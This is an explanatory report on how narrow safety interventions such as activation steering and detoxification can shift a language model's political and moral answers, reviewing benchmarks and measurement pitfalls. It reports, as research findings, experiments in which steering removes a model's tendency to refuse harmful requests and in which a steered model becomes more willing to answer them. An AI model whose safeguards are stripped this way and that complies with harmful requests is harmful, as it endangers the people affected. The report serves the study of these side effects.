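# Auditing the Unintended Value Shifts Caused by Narrow Safety Interventions

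## What counts as an unintended value shift?

An unintended value shift is a change in the political, moral or cultural positions a language model expresses, caused by an adjustment made for some other purpose. This report covers shifts caused by narrow safety interventions, which are changes to a model meant to reduce only one specific harm, such as toxic language or false statements. The result the developer wanted is called the target effect, and a change in any other behaviour is called an off-target shift.

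Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes produces insults, so its developers apply a technique that pushes the model away from toxic language, and the insults become rare. People also ask this chatbot about immigration and abortion, and the developers do not know whether those answers have changed. The usual tests would not detect such a change. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), for instance, presents a method that cuts toxicity about eightfold in two small models. It tests for side effects by measuring the fluency of the text and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. *GAPS* (2026), a more recent method, was tested for side effects in the same two ways. A model could pass both tests and still answer a question about border policy differently from before.

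Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards or away from one behaviour at a time and scored 67 behaviours after each intervention. A typical intervention changed about 22 to 33 of the other behaviours by a statistically significant amount, while steering in random directions changed almost nothing. The behaviours ranged from coding habits to the handling of risky requests, so the study shows that the effects of such interventions spread, but not whether they spread to politics. That is good reason to look for unintended value shifts.

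### How developers change a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. The computation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by pretraining, in which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions on huge quantities of text. Skill at continuing text does not make a model safe or good at any particular task, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out, so developers train it further. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard sequence, in which developers train the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.

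Both stages are forms of fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples or preferences. Fine-tuning overwrites the model's parameters, so comparing the model before and after requires a saved copy of the earlier version.

Steering leaves the parameters alone and interferes with the model while it runs. Each layer of the model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them on to the next layer. To find a direction for toxicity, a developer can run the model on prompts that bring out toxic language and on prompts that suppress it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. In the notation of Ong and colleagues, steering then replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with

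*h′ = h + α n v*

where *v* is the direction scaled to length one, *n* adjusts for the size of activations at that layer, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the behaviour. Other versions delete the direction from the activations instead of adding to it; Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compare both sorts. Either way the developer can switch the intervention off again, so one model serves as its own point of comparison.

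Neither route is new. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) trained the early model GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a harmless prompt fell from 48% to 23%. They also tried a forerunner of steering, which altered the model's internal representations as it generated text.

### What a toxicity score is

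In such experiments, text counts as "toxic" if a classifier, a second program that labels text, gives it a high score. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that tends to make people leave a conversation. Perspective scores text from 0 to 1, and they counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used the service to evaluate their models' output, according to the Jigsaw manager interviewed in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Other studies use a different classifier or have a language model judge the text.

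Researchers disagree about how much such a number means. Gehman and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an artificial collection of texts, half of them toxic, which resembles no real body of writing. They also note that the classifier once rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence names an identity. *One Vector or Many?* (2026), a paper on steering against toxic language, warns that lower scores do not guarantee less harmful text. The measurement of the chatbot's target effect is therefore only as reliable as the classifier. A model could also in principle earn a lower score by avoiding any mention of certain groups of people, which would be hard to do without affecting what it writes about immigration.

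### Stance as a pattern in outputs

An audit can leave open whether a language model holds values. The research literature is little help with that question. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, and 79% of them gave no definition or description of values. An audit needs only a behavioural definition, in which a model's stance is the position it expresses on a contested question, as shown by the pattern of its answers.

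To measure this, Bhatia and colleagues ask a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics and collect five responses to each question. GPT-4o then estimates the probabilities that each response supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. The researchers average these probabilities over each topic to get the model's stance on it. On a sample of 100 responses, two of them agreed with GPT-4o's classification 92% of the time.

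An item is any single question, statement or vote used in such a measurement, and items differ in the kind of stance they measure. Political items concern what governments and laws should do. One example comes from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz whose 62 statements are reprinted in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024): "Abortion, when the woman's life is not threatened, should always be illegal." Moral items concern whether conduct is right or wrong, regardless of the law, such as the same quiz's statement "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral." Cultural items concern the customs and obligations that societies hand down. For example, the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people around the world, asks whether they agree that "adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents".

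These categories are not sharply defined. Abortion is both a moral and a political question, and cultural norms can change quickly within one country. King's College London found in the survey's data that the share of Britons who named obedience as an especially important quality for children fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022. Moral and political answers are also correlated. According to Graham, Haidt and Nosek's (2008) scoring sheet for the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, American liberals score a little above moderates on care and fairness and much below them on the other three scales, while conservatives generally show the reverse pattern. Still, a model's answers might change on one kind of item and not on another, and a single combined score would hide that.

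### A difference instead of a level

The off-target shift is the score after the intervention minus the score before it, on the same items:

*shift = S(after) − S(before)*

Bhatia and colleagues call the same quantity "drift magnitude". When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral response about immigration rose by 0.38.

Whether a model is biased is harder to establish than whether its values have shifted, because bias is measured from some neutral point. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no such point exists, because moderate views are also a political position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. A shift can be measured without agreeing on a neutral point. Two people who disagree about what a neutral answer on immigration would be can still agree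 that a model used to give 40 right-leaning answers and now gives 30, though whether that change is an improvement remains a political judgement. Siu and colleagues report their political measure only as a change from the unsteered model and warn readers not to treat it as an absolute position.

A difference has a second advantage. Suppose the questionnaire itself leans, so that every score equals the model's position *p* plus a constant error *e*. Then

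*(p₂ + e) − (p₁ + e) = p₂ − p₁*

and the error drops out. It drops out only if it is the same both times, though. Jigsaw more than once retrained Perspective without announcing it properly, and Hartmann and colleagues recount what happened when other researchers rescored the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, and not a word of the texts had changed. A developer who had scored a model's replies before the update and again after it could have credited an intervention with the work of the update. The service closes for good on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so scores from it will soon have no "after" to go with them.

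Developers can freeze a classifier, a judge model and the wording of the prompts, but not how the model itself responds to an item, because the intervention changes the model. They therefore need measurement invariance, which means that each item relates to the underlying position in the same way before and after the intervention. Surveys of people have the same problem. Iurino and Saucier tested a short form of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* in 27 countries and had difficulty fitting its items to the five-part structure predicted by the theory behind it. If respondents in two countries interpret an item differently, a gap between their scores may be weak evidence of a moral difference. Likewise, an intervention could change how a model responds to agree-or-disagree questions without changing its positions.

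### Four changes that look alike

An invented example shows how easily this goes wrong. The chatbot's developers give it 100 statements, each worded so that agreement is the right-leaning answer. The chatbot replies in its own words, and a judge program classifies each reply as right-leaning, left-leaning or neither. It classifies 40 replies as right-leaning before steering and 30 after. The table gives four possible explanations for this drop. Its last column shows the number of right-leaning replies when the developers reverse every statement, so that agreement is the left-leaning answer.

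| | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Neither | Right-leaning, statements reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| After: changed position | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| After: weaker habit of agreeing | 30 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| After: more refusals | 30 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| After: softer tone | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Only the first of the four is a shift in stance. The chatbot has moved to the left-leaning side on ten questions, and it stays there when the wording changes.

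In the second case the chatbot agrees ten fewer times with each set of statements, whatever they say. This looks like a move to the left on the original statements and a move to the right on the reversed ones, and the average of the two is still 40. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Language models have similar habits, though apparently not the same ones as people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) took questions with two named options and rephrased them as yes-or-no questions for five models. In English, the models then chose the second option, now a "no", between 31% and 203% more often. Braun interprets this as a bias towards the word "no", whatever it means, but his counts only partly support that. When he asked whether the models *disagreed*, so that "no" meant the first option,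 all five said "no" less often than they had chosen that option in the original questions. His texts were legal documents, and he did not test whether steering or fine-tuning changes the habit. If either does, an audit whose statements all lean the same political way could not distinguish that change from a change in political views.

The third chatbot declines a quarter of the questions, at the same rate on both sides. Of its 75 answers, 30 are right-leaning, which is still 40%. Real models often decline in less obvious ways. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass statements with the four official answers, without insisting on a choice, and examined 100 of the replies that didn't pick one. In nearly all of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were outright refusals; 63% argued both sides and 22% argued one. The rise in neutral responses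 that Bhatia and colleagues measured may be of this kind, since they trained on conversations from a model known for "refusal-style" neutrality. Fisher and colleagues note that refusals can also bias the system as a whole, even though no single reply takes a position, if the model declines only the questions that one side would like answered.

In the last case, the chatbot keeps the same position in all 40 of its right-leaning answers but words ten of them so mildly that the judge program labels them "neither". A careful human reader would still label them right-leaning. Tone and position are separable enough that *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) treats toxicity, politeness and stance as separate steering targets, though steering one may still change the others. When an intervention targets toxic language, mistaking a change in tone for a change in position is the first error to expect,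 because the developers set out to soften the tone. If a reply that used to oppose immigration with an insult now opposes it politely, and the judge program labels it neutral, the scores will show a political shift even though the reply's position hasn't changed.

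## What does steering against toxicity change besides toxicity?

Researchers have known since 2021 that making a language model less toxic can also make it worse at handling African American English and text about minority groups. Almost no one has tested whether it also changes the model's answers on politics, morality or culture. It might, because the methods for removing toxicity learn from the difference between toxic and clean text, which can include political views as well as politeness.

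### How developers detoxify a model

One approach is to change the training data. The developer scores every document with a toxicity classifier, discards those above a threshold and trains on the rest. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did this at DeepMind with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a large collection of web pages. Their strictest threshold, a Perspective score of 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Fine-tuning a finished model on non-toxic text, as Gehman and colleagues did with GPT-2, takes less compute.

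Other methods use a classifier while the model generates text. Output filtering generates several continuations and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. PPLM ("plug and play language models") adjusts the model's activations before the model produces the next word. It uses a small classifier to calculate which change would make the activations look less toxic, then shifts them slightly in that direction. GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained on non-toxic text.

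These methods all reduce toxicity, at least as measured by a classifier. Welbl and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each harmless prompt from their unmodified model, and at least one was toxic for 44% of prompts. The strictest training filter cut that to 17%, PPLM to 25% and output filtering to 5%. Combining the three cut it to 1%.

Steering needs only a direction while the model runs, not a classifier. The direction is usually the difference between the model's average activations on toxic text and on clean text. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) computed the direction from 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*.

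A newer variant subtracts a narrower direction than the average difference. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from many thousands. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. They fed in a string of profane and derogatory words, noted which features responded most, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. Then they subtracted a chosen feature's direction, either at every word or only where the feature was active. At higher strengths, subtracting a single feature at every word reduced toxicity more than five earlier methods did.

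### Dialect and identity

The best evidence of side effects comes from the older detoxification methods. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 using fine-tuning on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. They then measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.) They tested on non-toxic tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, so that only the dialect differed. They also used a set of non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

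PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned identities. With GeDi, the dialect gap grew as the strength increased. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the matching tweets for the original GPT-2, and almost 400 times as high for the most strongly detoxified version. That last figure comes from an extreme setting, but the gap widened with strength for every method whose strength could be varied. Crowdworkers found a dialect gap in the generated text too. They compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2, and chose GeDi's as the more on-topic half as often for African American English prompts as for the others.

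Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the labelled examples. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English tend to mark it as toxic when it isn't. Much toxic writing is also aimed at minorities, so words that name them appear more often in the examples labelled toxic. A method that learns toxicity from these examples therefore steers the model away from the dialect and the identity words as well as the insults. Since the effect appeared with several different techniques, the shared data is a more likely cause than any one technique. The paper also cites Microsoft's deployed chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

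Welbl and colleagues found much the same when they filtered training data, and their results show that detoxification can create a gap where there was none. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses (the logarithm of perplexity) of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering made it worse at predicting both, but especially sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

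Ordinary quality checks missed this. Human raters found the detoxified models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before, with differences of 4% at most. Even loss can miss it, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filtering. If a filter lets through at least a fraction *ε* of what the model writes, it can raise the loss on a text of *n* words (strictly, word pieces) by no more than

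*−ln(ε) / n*

per word. Take a filter that blocks every text mentioning an actress, and suppose one text in a hundred still passes. On a 100-word text the loss rises by at most 0.05 per word, although the filter has removed a whole subject from the output. For an audit this means that a large change in loss is good evidence of a side effect, while a small one is poor evidence that there is none.

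Later work has found related biases at other stages of development. According to a summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), *Data Caricatures* (2025) showed that the filters used to clean pretraining data remove African American English disproportionately, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) showed that reward models, which score responses during fine-tuning, tend to give it lower scores. The same summary describes a study by Hofmann and colleagues, more directly about values, in which language models described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. An audit that mentions race explicitly could therefore record an improvement that disappears when someone writes in the dialect.

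However, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) concludes that safeguards may restrain a model's tendency to adjust its style to the user's dialect. It compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version. When the questions were in African American English, the uncensored model's explanations scored 11% higher on a readability formula, meaning that it simplified them more, while its accuracy barely changed. Uncensoring a model changes it more broadly than reversing one narrow intervention would, so this doesn't refute the 2021 results, but it is a reason not to assume that they apply to current chatbots.

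### The politics of detoxifying text

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, provide the only political measurement among these detoxification studies. Their method manufactures text that makes a model less toxic when the model trains on it. They first fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on 25,150 examples of hate speech. Then they generated new text, favouring words that the original model considered likely and the toxic copy did not. The score for a piece of text *x* is

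*s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x)*

and a high score marks text that the hate-speech training made less probable. Fine-tuning on the result worked on other models too. With LLaMA2-7B, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 58% to 29%.

Lu and colleagues then used a classifier to label the manufactured detoxifying text as politically left, right or centre. The classifier labelled 50.8% of GPT-2's unsteered text left and 23.3% right. It labelled 44.6% of the detoxifying text left and 30.2% right, and the share labelled centre hardly changed. Lu and colleagues describe this as a more balanced stance and suggest that the method can help neutralise political bias.

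However, the percentages describe the training text, not the stance of any model trained on it. Researchers built the classifier for news articles, but here it sorted machine-written text of a different kind, and Lu and colleagues give no margin of error for the percentages. A model trained on somewhat more right-leaning text may or may not answer a question about immigration differently, and someone would have to test the model to find out.

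Such a test would also need a control. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on plain GPT-2 text, and that alone lowered toxicity. For Falcon-7B, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 60% to 46%, compared with a fall to 33% with the detoxifying text. If political answers also changed, part of the change might come from training on any GPT-2 text.

It is unclear why the text shifted to the right. The hate speech concerned gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, which may have made the toxic copy more likely to generate text about those subjects in general. The score would then penalise those subjects even in friendly text. If the classifier associates them with left-leaning news, removing them would look like a move to the right. Xu and colleagues describe the same mechanism for identity words, but nobody has tested it here.

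### How politics could enter a toxicity direction

A steering direction made by subtracting one average from another contains every systematic difference between the toxic and clean text, including any political difference. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 726,566 posts on X from the five weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. A language model labelled each post left, right or neutral, and OpenAI's moderation classifier decided whether it was toxic. Overall, 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 21.4% of right-leaning posts were toxic, but the gap was much larger on some issues.

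The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs. The last two are simple arithmetic showing what happens if a developer starts with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning posts on an issue and sorts them into a toxic pile and a clean pile.

| Issue | Toxic, left-leaning posts | Toxic, right-leaning posts | Right-leaning share of toxic pile | Right-leaning share of clean pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
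| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% | 67% | 44% |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% | 66% | 44% |
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% | 58% | 40% |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% | 51% | 50% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% | 48% | 50% |

Suppose that toxicity adds a vector *t* to a model's activations, and that a right-leaning post differs from a left-leaning one by a vector *d*. The toxic-minus-clean direction from the immigration posts is then

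*v = t + (0.67 − 0.44) d = t + 0.23 d*

and a developer who subtracts *v* to remove toxicity also subtracts some of *d*, which pushes the model to the left. With posts about the economy the political term nearly vanishes. It would vanish altogether if the developer first balanced the two piles politically, and that suggests a test. If a balanced direction reduces toxicity just as well and political answers stop moving, the imbalance was the cause.

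Steering against toxicity may be more likely to push a model towards neutrality than to the left or right. Only 4.0% of neutral posts were toxic. Given the overall shares that Cao and colleagues report, neutral posts would make up about 9% of a toxic set drawn from the whole collection and about 38% of a non-toxic set. This difference is bigger than the one between left and right. Subtracting the resulting direction could make a model more noncommittal, which an audit might easily mistake for a softer tone.

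None of this should be treated as a prediction. Developers don't usually build toxicity directions from election posts, and the link between toxicity and ideology changes with the source. *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) used Perspective scores and found that conservatives posted slightly fewer toxic top-level comments than liberals. The *UniDetox* text moved right, whereas the immigration posts would imply a move left. The labels are uncertain too. Cao and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers have difficulty distinguishing descriptions of violence from attacks on people, which could inflate the scores of posts about crime. Human labels depend partly on the rater. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), conservative raters judged posts in African American English more offensive than other raters did.

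The hardest objection is that even if a toxicity direction overlaps with a political one, the overlap may be a poor guide to what the model does. Ong and colleagues tested whether the similarity between two steering directions predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. Their best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. So although the arithmetic above shows how political content could get into a direction, only an experiment can show whether that content affects the model's answers.

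### What developers check instead

*Breaking Bad Tokens* is a good example of current practice because its checks are more thorough than most. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade 250 continuations for coherence. They ran seven standard benchmarks covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension and similar skills. They also asked a steered chat model about the history of swear words and why racial slurs are harmful, then read the replies and found that it could still answer.

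With Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply, coherence mostly held, and the largest drop on a benchmark was about 2%. With the much smaller GPT-2, nearly every continuation was incoherent at the higher steering strengths, yet the benchmark scores barely moved, apart from a fall of about 6% on one reading test. Goyal and colleagues interpret the stable scores as a sign that the model kept its knowledge, which is plausible because these benchmarks ask a model to choose among given answers rather than write. But if scores on seven benchmarks can stay nearly level while a model loses the ability to write coherently, the benchmarks are unlikely to detect a change in its views on a subject such as abortion.

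A short search of recent preprints found no experiment that steers a model against toxic language and then measures its answers to political, moral and cultural questions, though one may exist. *SteeringSafety*, by Siu and colleagues, comes closest, with a steering test built on ToxiGen, a collection of subtly hateful text about social groups. Ong and colleagues scored neither toxicity nor stance.

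Lee and colleagues had most of what they needed for a moral version of the experiment. For the same six models, they built a toxicity direction and a morality direction, using 512 pairs of short stories in which a character acts well or badly for the morality direction. They also had a classifier for each quality. They report each direction's effect on its own quality, but not on the other. Even that comparison would cover only part of the question, because their moral score measures whether a character in a story follows a social norm, and most people agree about those cases. Testing contested questions such as abortion would require separate items.

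## Does steering against other harms move political and moral answers?

Steering against other harms has moved political answers in some small models. Siu and colleagues steered chat models against hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements, and then had each model choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions. Gemma-2-2B's choices moved left by up to 28% and Llama-3.1-8B's moved right by up to 25%, though the steering wasn't intended to change either model's politics. This is good evidence that a narrow intervention can disturb political answers, but the scoring method makes it hard to tell how much the models' positions really changed.

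### How the benchmark works

Siu and colleagues presented their benchmark, *SteeringSafety*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The main experiments use three open models fine-tuned for chat, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters: Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The tests come from 18 datasets on subjects such as hallucination, social bias, flattery, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

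In each experiment, the researchers steered a model on one target and then ran the other tests to see what else changed. Two targets were kinds of hallucination: intrinsic, which means contradicting a document the user supplied, and extrinsic, which means getting facts wrong without a document to rely on. Two more were kinds of bias, tested with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and ToxiGen, in which the model agrees or disagrees with toxic statements about demographic groups. The researchers also tried removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which had the largest side effects overall.

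They compared five steering methods, all of which start from contrasting sets of examples:

- Difference in means (DIM) finds the direction by subtracting averages, as in steering against toxicity, and deletes it throughout the model. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length one, the activations *v* become *v − (v·d)d*.
- Affine concept editing (ACE) uses the same kind of direction, but resets that component to its average on the negative examples instead of to zero.
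- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) rewrites the examples as two-option questions and adds a multiple of the direction it finds.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most and adds a multiple of that.
- Linear artificial tomography (LAT) uses prompts that name the concept explicitly and intervenes at several layers.

For each method, the researchers searched the model's middle layers and, if the method had an adjustable strength, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They kept the setting that scored best on separate examples of the target, so they did not consider politics or morality when choosing it.

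### How it scores politics and morality

The political test uses 750 items from TwinViews-13k, a collection that Fulay and colleagues published in 2024. Each item pairs a left-leaning opinion with a right-leaning one, and the model chooses which it agrees with. An invented example pairs "The government should raise the minimum wage" with "The government should leave wages to employers and workers". The score is the percentage of items on which the model chooses the left-leaning opinion. Siu and colleagues picked that convention arbitrarily, so a higher score is not better.

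Pairing the opinions guards against acquiescence, because a model has to reject one opinion to accept the other. But the model cannot hedge or decline to choose, so the test would not detect a shift toward neutrality.

In the standard experiments, 67% of Llama's answers to the political items were neither of the two permitted letters, compared with 35% of Gemma's and 0.1% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. An earlier version of the paper therefore left Llama's political results out of its main figures, on the grounds that the changes had more to do with how the model formulated its answers than with its political views. The later version ignores what the model writes and counts the letter to which it assigns the higher probability as its choice.

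That makes every item scorable, but the two models with the large political shifts are the two that often would not pick a side. A user asking Llama the same questions would usually have got some other kind of answer. The probabilities are still evidence of what the intervention did inside the model, but they are weaker evidence of what people would read.

Counting only the more probable letter can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose that on 28 items out of 100, a model gives the right-leaning letter a probability of 51% and the left-leaning one 49%. If steering reverses those two numbers, the model's score moves 28 points to the left, although its probabilities have moved by only two points on those items and not at all on the rest. There is no evidence that this happened in Gemma. Reporting the average change in probability next to the change in choices would help show whether it did.

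The moral test uses 750 commonsense dilemmas from the ETHICS benchmark, which the researchers took from a larger test suite, DecodingTrust. The score is the percentage of dilemmas for which the model gives the answer the benchmark counts as correct. A falling score could mean that the model departs more often from ordinary moral judgement or that it has become worse at the task, but neither would show its position on a contested question.

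### Measuring side effects with one number

Siu and colleagues summarise each experiment with two numbers. Effectiveness is how much the model improves on the target. Entanglement is the size of the changes everywhere else:

*entanglement = √[ (1/N) Σ (score after − score before)² ]*

where the sum runs over the *N* datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes stops a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another.

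Suppose, for example, that steering against hallucination improves the scores on two target datasets by 6 and 10 points, so that effectiveness is 8 on average. Of 16 other datasets, 15 stay exactly the same and the political score moves 28 points to the left. Entanglement is then

*√(28² / 16) = 7*

and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is 8/7, or about 1.1. Entanglement would also be 7 if the political score had moved 28 points to the right, or if all 16 datasets had moved by 7 points each. The formula is useful for comparing steering methods, but anyone concerned about politics has to look at the political score itself.

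That score also needs to stay separate for each model, because averaging a 28-point move to the left with a 25-point move to the right gives 1.5 points, which would look like no effect.

### What steering against hallucination did

The wide political swings came from steering against intrinsic hallucination, in tasks where the model has to stay faithful to a document. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. The swings were especially large when the researchers left out a filter that normally rejects disruptive directions.

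The content of the examples alone can't easily explain why the two models shifted in opposite directions. If one side of the hallucination contrast had happened to contain more left-leaning material, as might happen with toxic posts about immigration, both models should have shifted the same way. The shift must also depend on how each model represents the material, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have independent directions for. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result from one model will hold for another, even with the same target and examples.

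An intervention can evidently have side effects even when it fails at its purpose. Gemma's political answers shifted without a reliable improvement on hallucination, the intended target. In the standard experiments, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for hallucination was negative with four of the five methods. Entanglement can't be negative, so Gemma's average performance on hallucination got worse with those four methods.

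Moral answers changed as well. The table gives the typical size of the change in percentage points, calculated with the entanglement formula across the three main models. This summary separates harmful changes from beneficial ones and excludes politics.

| Behaviour outside the target | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Social behaviours, such as flattery | 4.2 | 3.7 |
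| Honesty and common misconceptions | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A change of 6.9 points equals about 52 of the 750 moral dilemmas. Harmful changes made up 90% of the total squared change. Reasoning scores, which developers usually do check, moved by only about one point.

Side effects also depend on the steering method. Steering Llama against extrinsic hallucination improved its performance on that target with both PCA and CAA, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination while CAA increased it.

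### The nearest case to steering against toxicity

Steering on ToxiGen makes the model better at rejecting hateful statements that someone else has written. Developers who detoxify a chatbot want the chatbot itself to write fewer insults, and steering on ToxiGen might not achieve that.

Siu and colleagues plot the effects of steering on ToxiGen for each model, but their numerical summary combines ToxiGen with BBQ. Across these two bias targets, moral accuracy typically changed by 3.4 points, or about 25 of the 750 dilemmas, and harmful changes made up 93% of the sum of squared changes. The summary has no corresponding number for political answers. Their discussion highlights political swings only for hallucination steering and describes bias steering mainly as disturbing hallucination rates, which is weak evidence that bias steering moved political answers less than hallucination steering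 did.

Steering against other harms may have moved political and moral answers less because its effects were weaker overall. The models were already fairly good at these tests, and effectiveness stayed below 20% even for successful bias interventions. A developer trying to remove frequent insults from a chatbot would probably need stronger steering, which might also increase the side effects.

The researchers also tested the reverse by steering the models to do better on the moral dilemmas. Llama improved by up to 21.2%, Gemma improved moderately, and Qwen barely improved. With ACE and CAA, Llama also became more biased on both BBQ and ToxiGen, rejecting hateful statements less often even though it judged everyday conduct better. Together with the fall in moral accuracy under bias steering, this suggests that developers can't rely on improving one kind of good behaviour to improve another.

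Bias steering may be particularly imprecise in chat models. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped behaviour in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. Aggregate scores did not show this difference. A proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that fine-tuning confines activations to a narrower range of directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. Much of the evidence on dialect and identity comes from GPT-2, a pretrained model. If this pattern is general, steering the fine-tuned chatbots people use could have side effects that experiments on GPT-2 would not reveal.

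All of these models are small by current standards, and size may matter. Siu and colleagues also ran the main tests on two smaller Qwen models and concluded that the general patterns held, but individual results were less consistent. With DIM, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for bias was −2.75 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 with 3 billion and 6.88 with 7 billion. A developer who tested DIM only on the smallest model would have rejected an intervention that worked well on the largest. The models also had to give their multiple-choice answers without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

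### Reducing the side effects

The filter that limited the political swings works by comparing the steered and unsteered models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For each prompt it compares the two models' probabilities for the next word, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*KL = Σ p log(p / q)*

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities the two models assign to the same word, and the sum runs over all possible words. The divergence is zero when the models agree completely. Siu and colleagues discard any steering direction whose average divergence exceeds 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Steering against hallucination was also at least as effective without it, so the filter reduces side effects but can weaken the intended effect.

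A threshold of 0.1 still leaves room for political change. If a model choosing between two words shifts from 50–50 to 71–29, the divergence is about 0.1. For the nearly indifferent model described earlier, which went from 51–49 to 49–51, it is about 0.0008. A direction could therefore reverse many forced choices about politics and still pass the filter easily, even if the filter used political prompts. Because the filter uses Alpaca's everyday instructions, it might miss a direction that disturbs only political answers. Adding political items and lowering the threshold for them would be an easy improvement, but it would protect only the subjects that the developer thought to include.

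Conditional steering leaves most prompts alone. It compares each prompt's activations with a reference direction and steers only if the similarity crosses a threshold. Against hallucination, this was generally more effective than unconditional steering, with or without the filter, and it caused only slightly more entanglement than the filtered version. It worked badly against bias. The researchers suspect that steering switched on too often because the bias prompts are too similar to the ordinary instructions they used to set the threshold.

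The success of conditional steering depends on how well the system recognises the prompts that need steering. For extrinsic hallucination in Gemma, the detectors achieved F1 scores of only 0.70 to 0.78. (F1 combines the share of relevant prompts that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.) Even with good detection, Llama with conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination became less moral, far more biased on ToxiGen and more willing to answer harmful requests.

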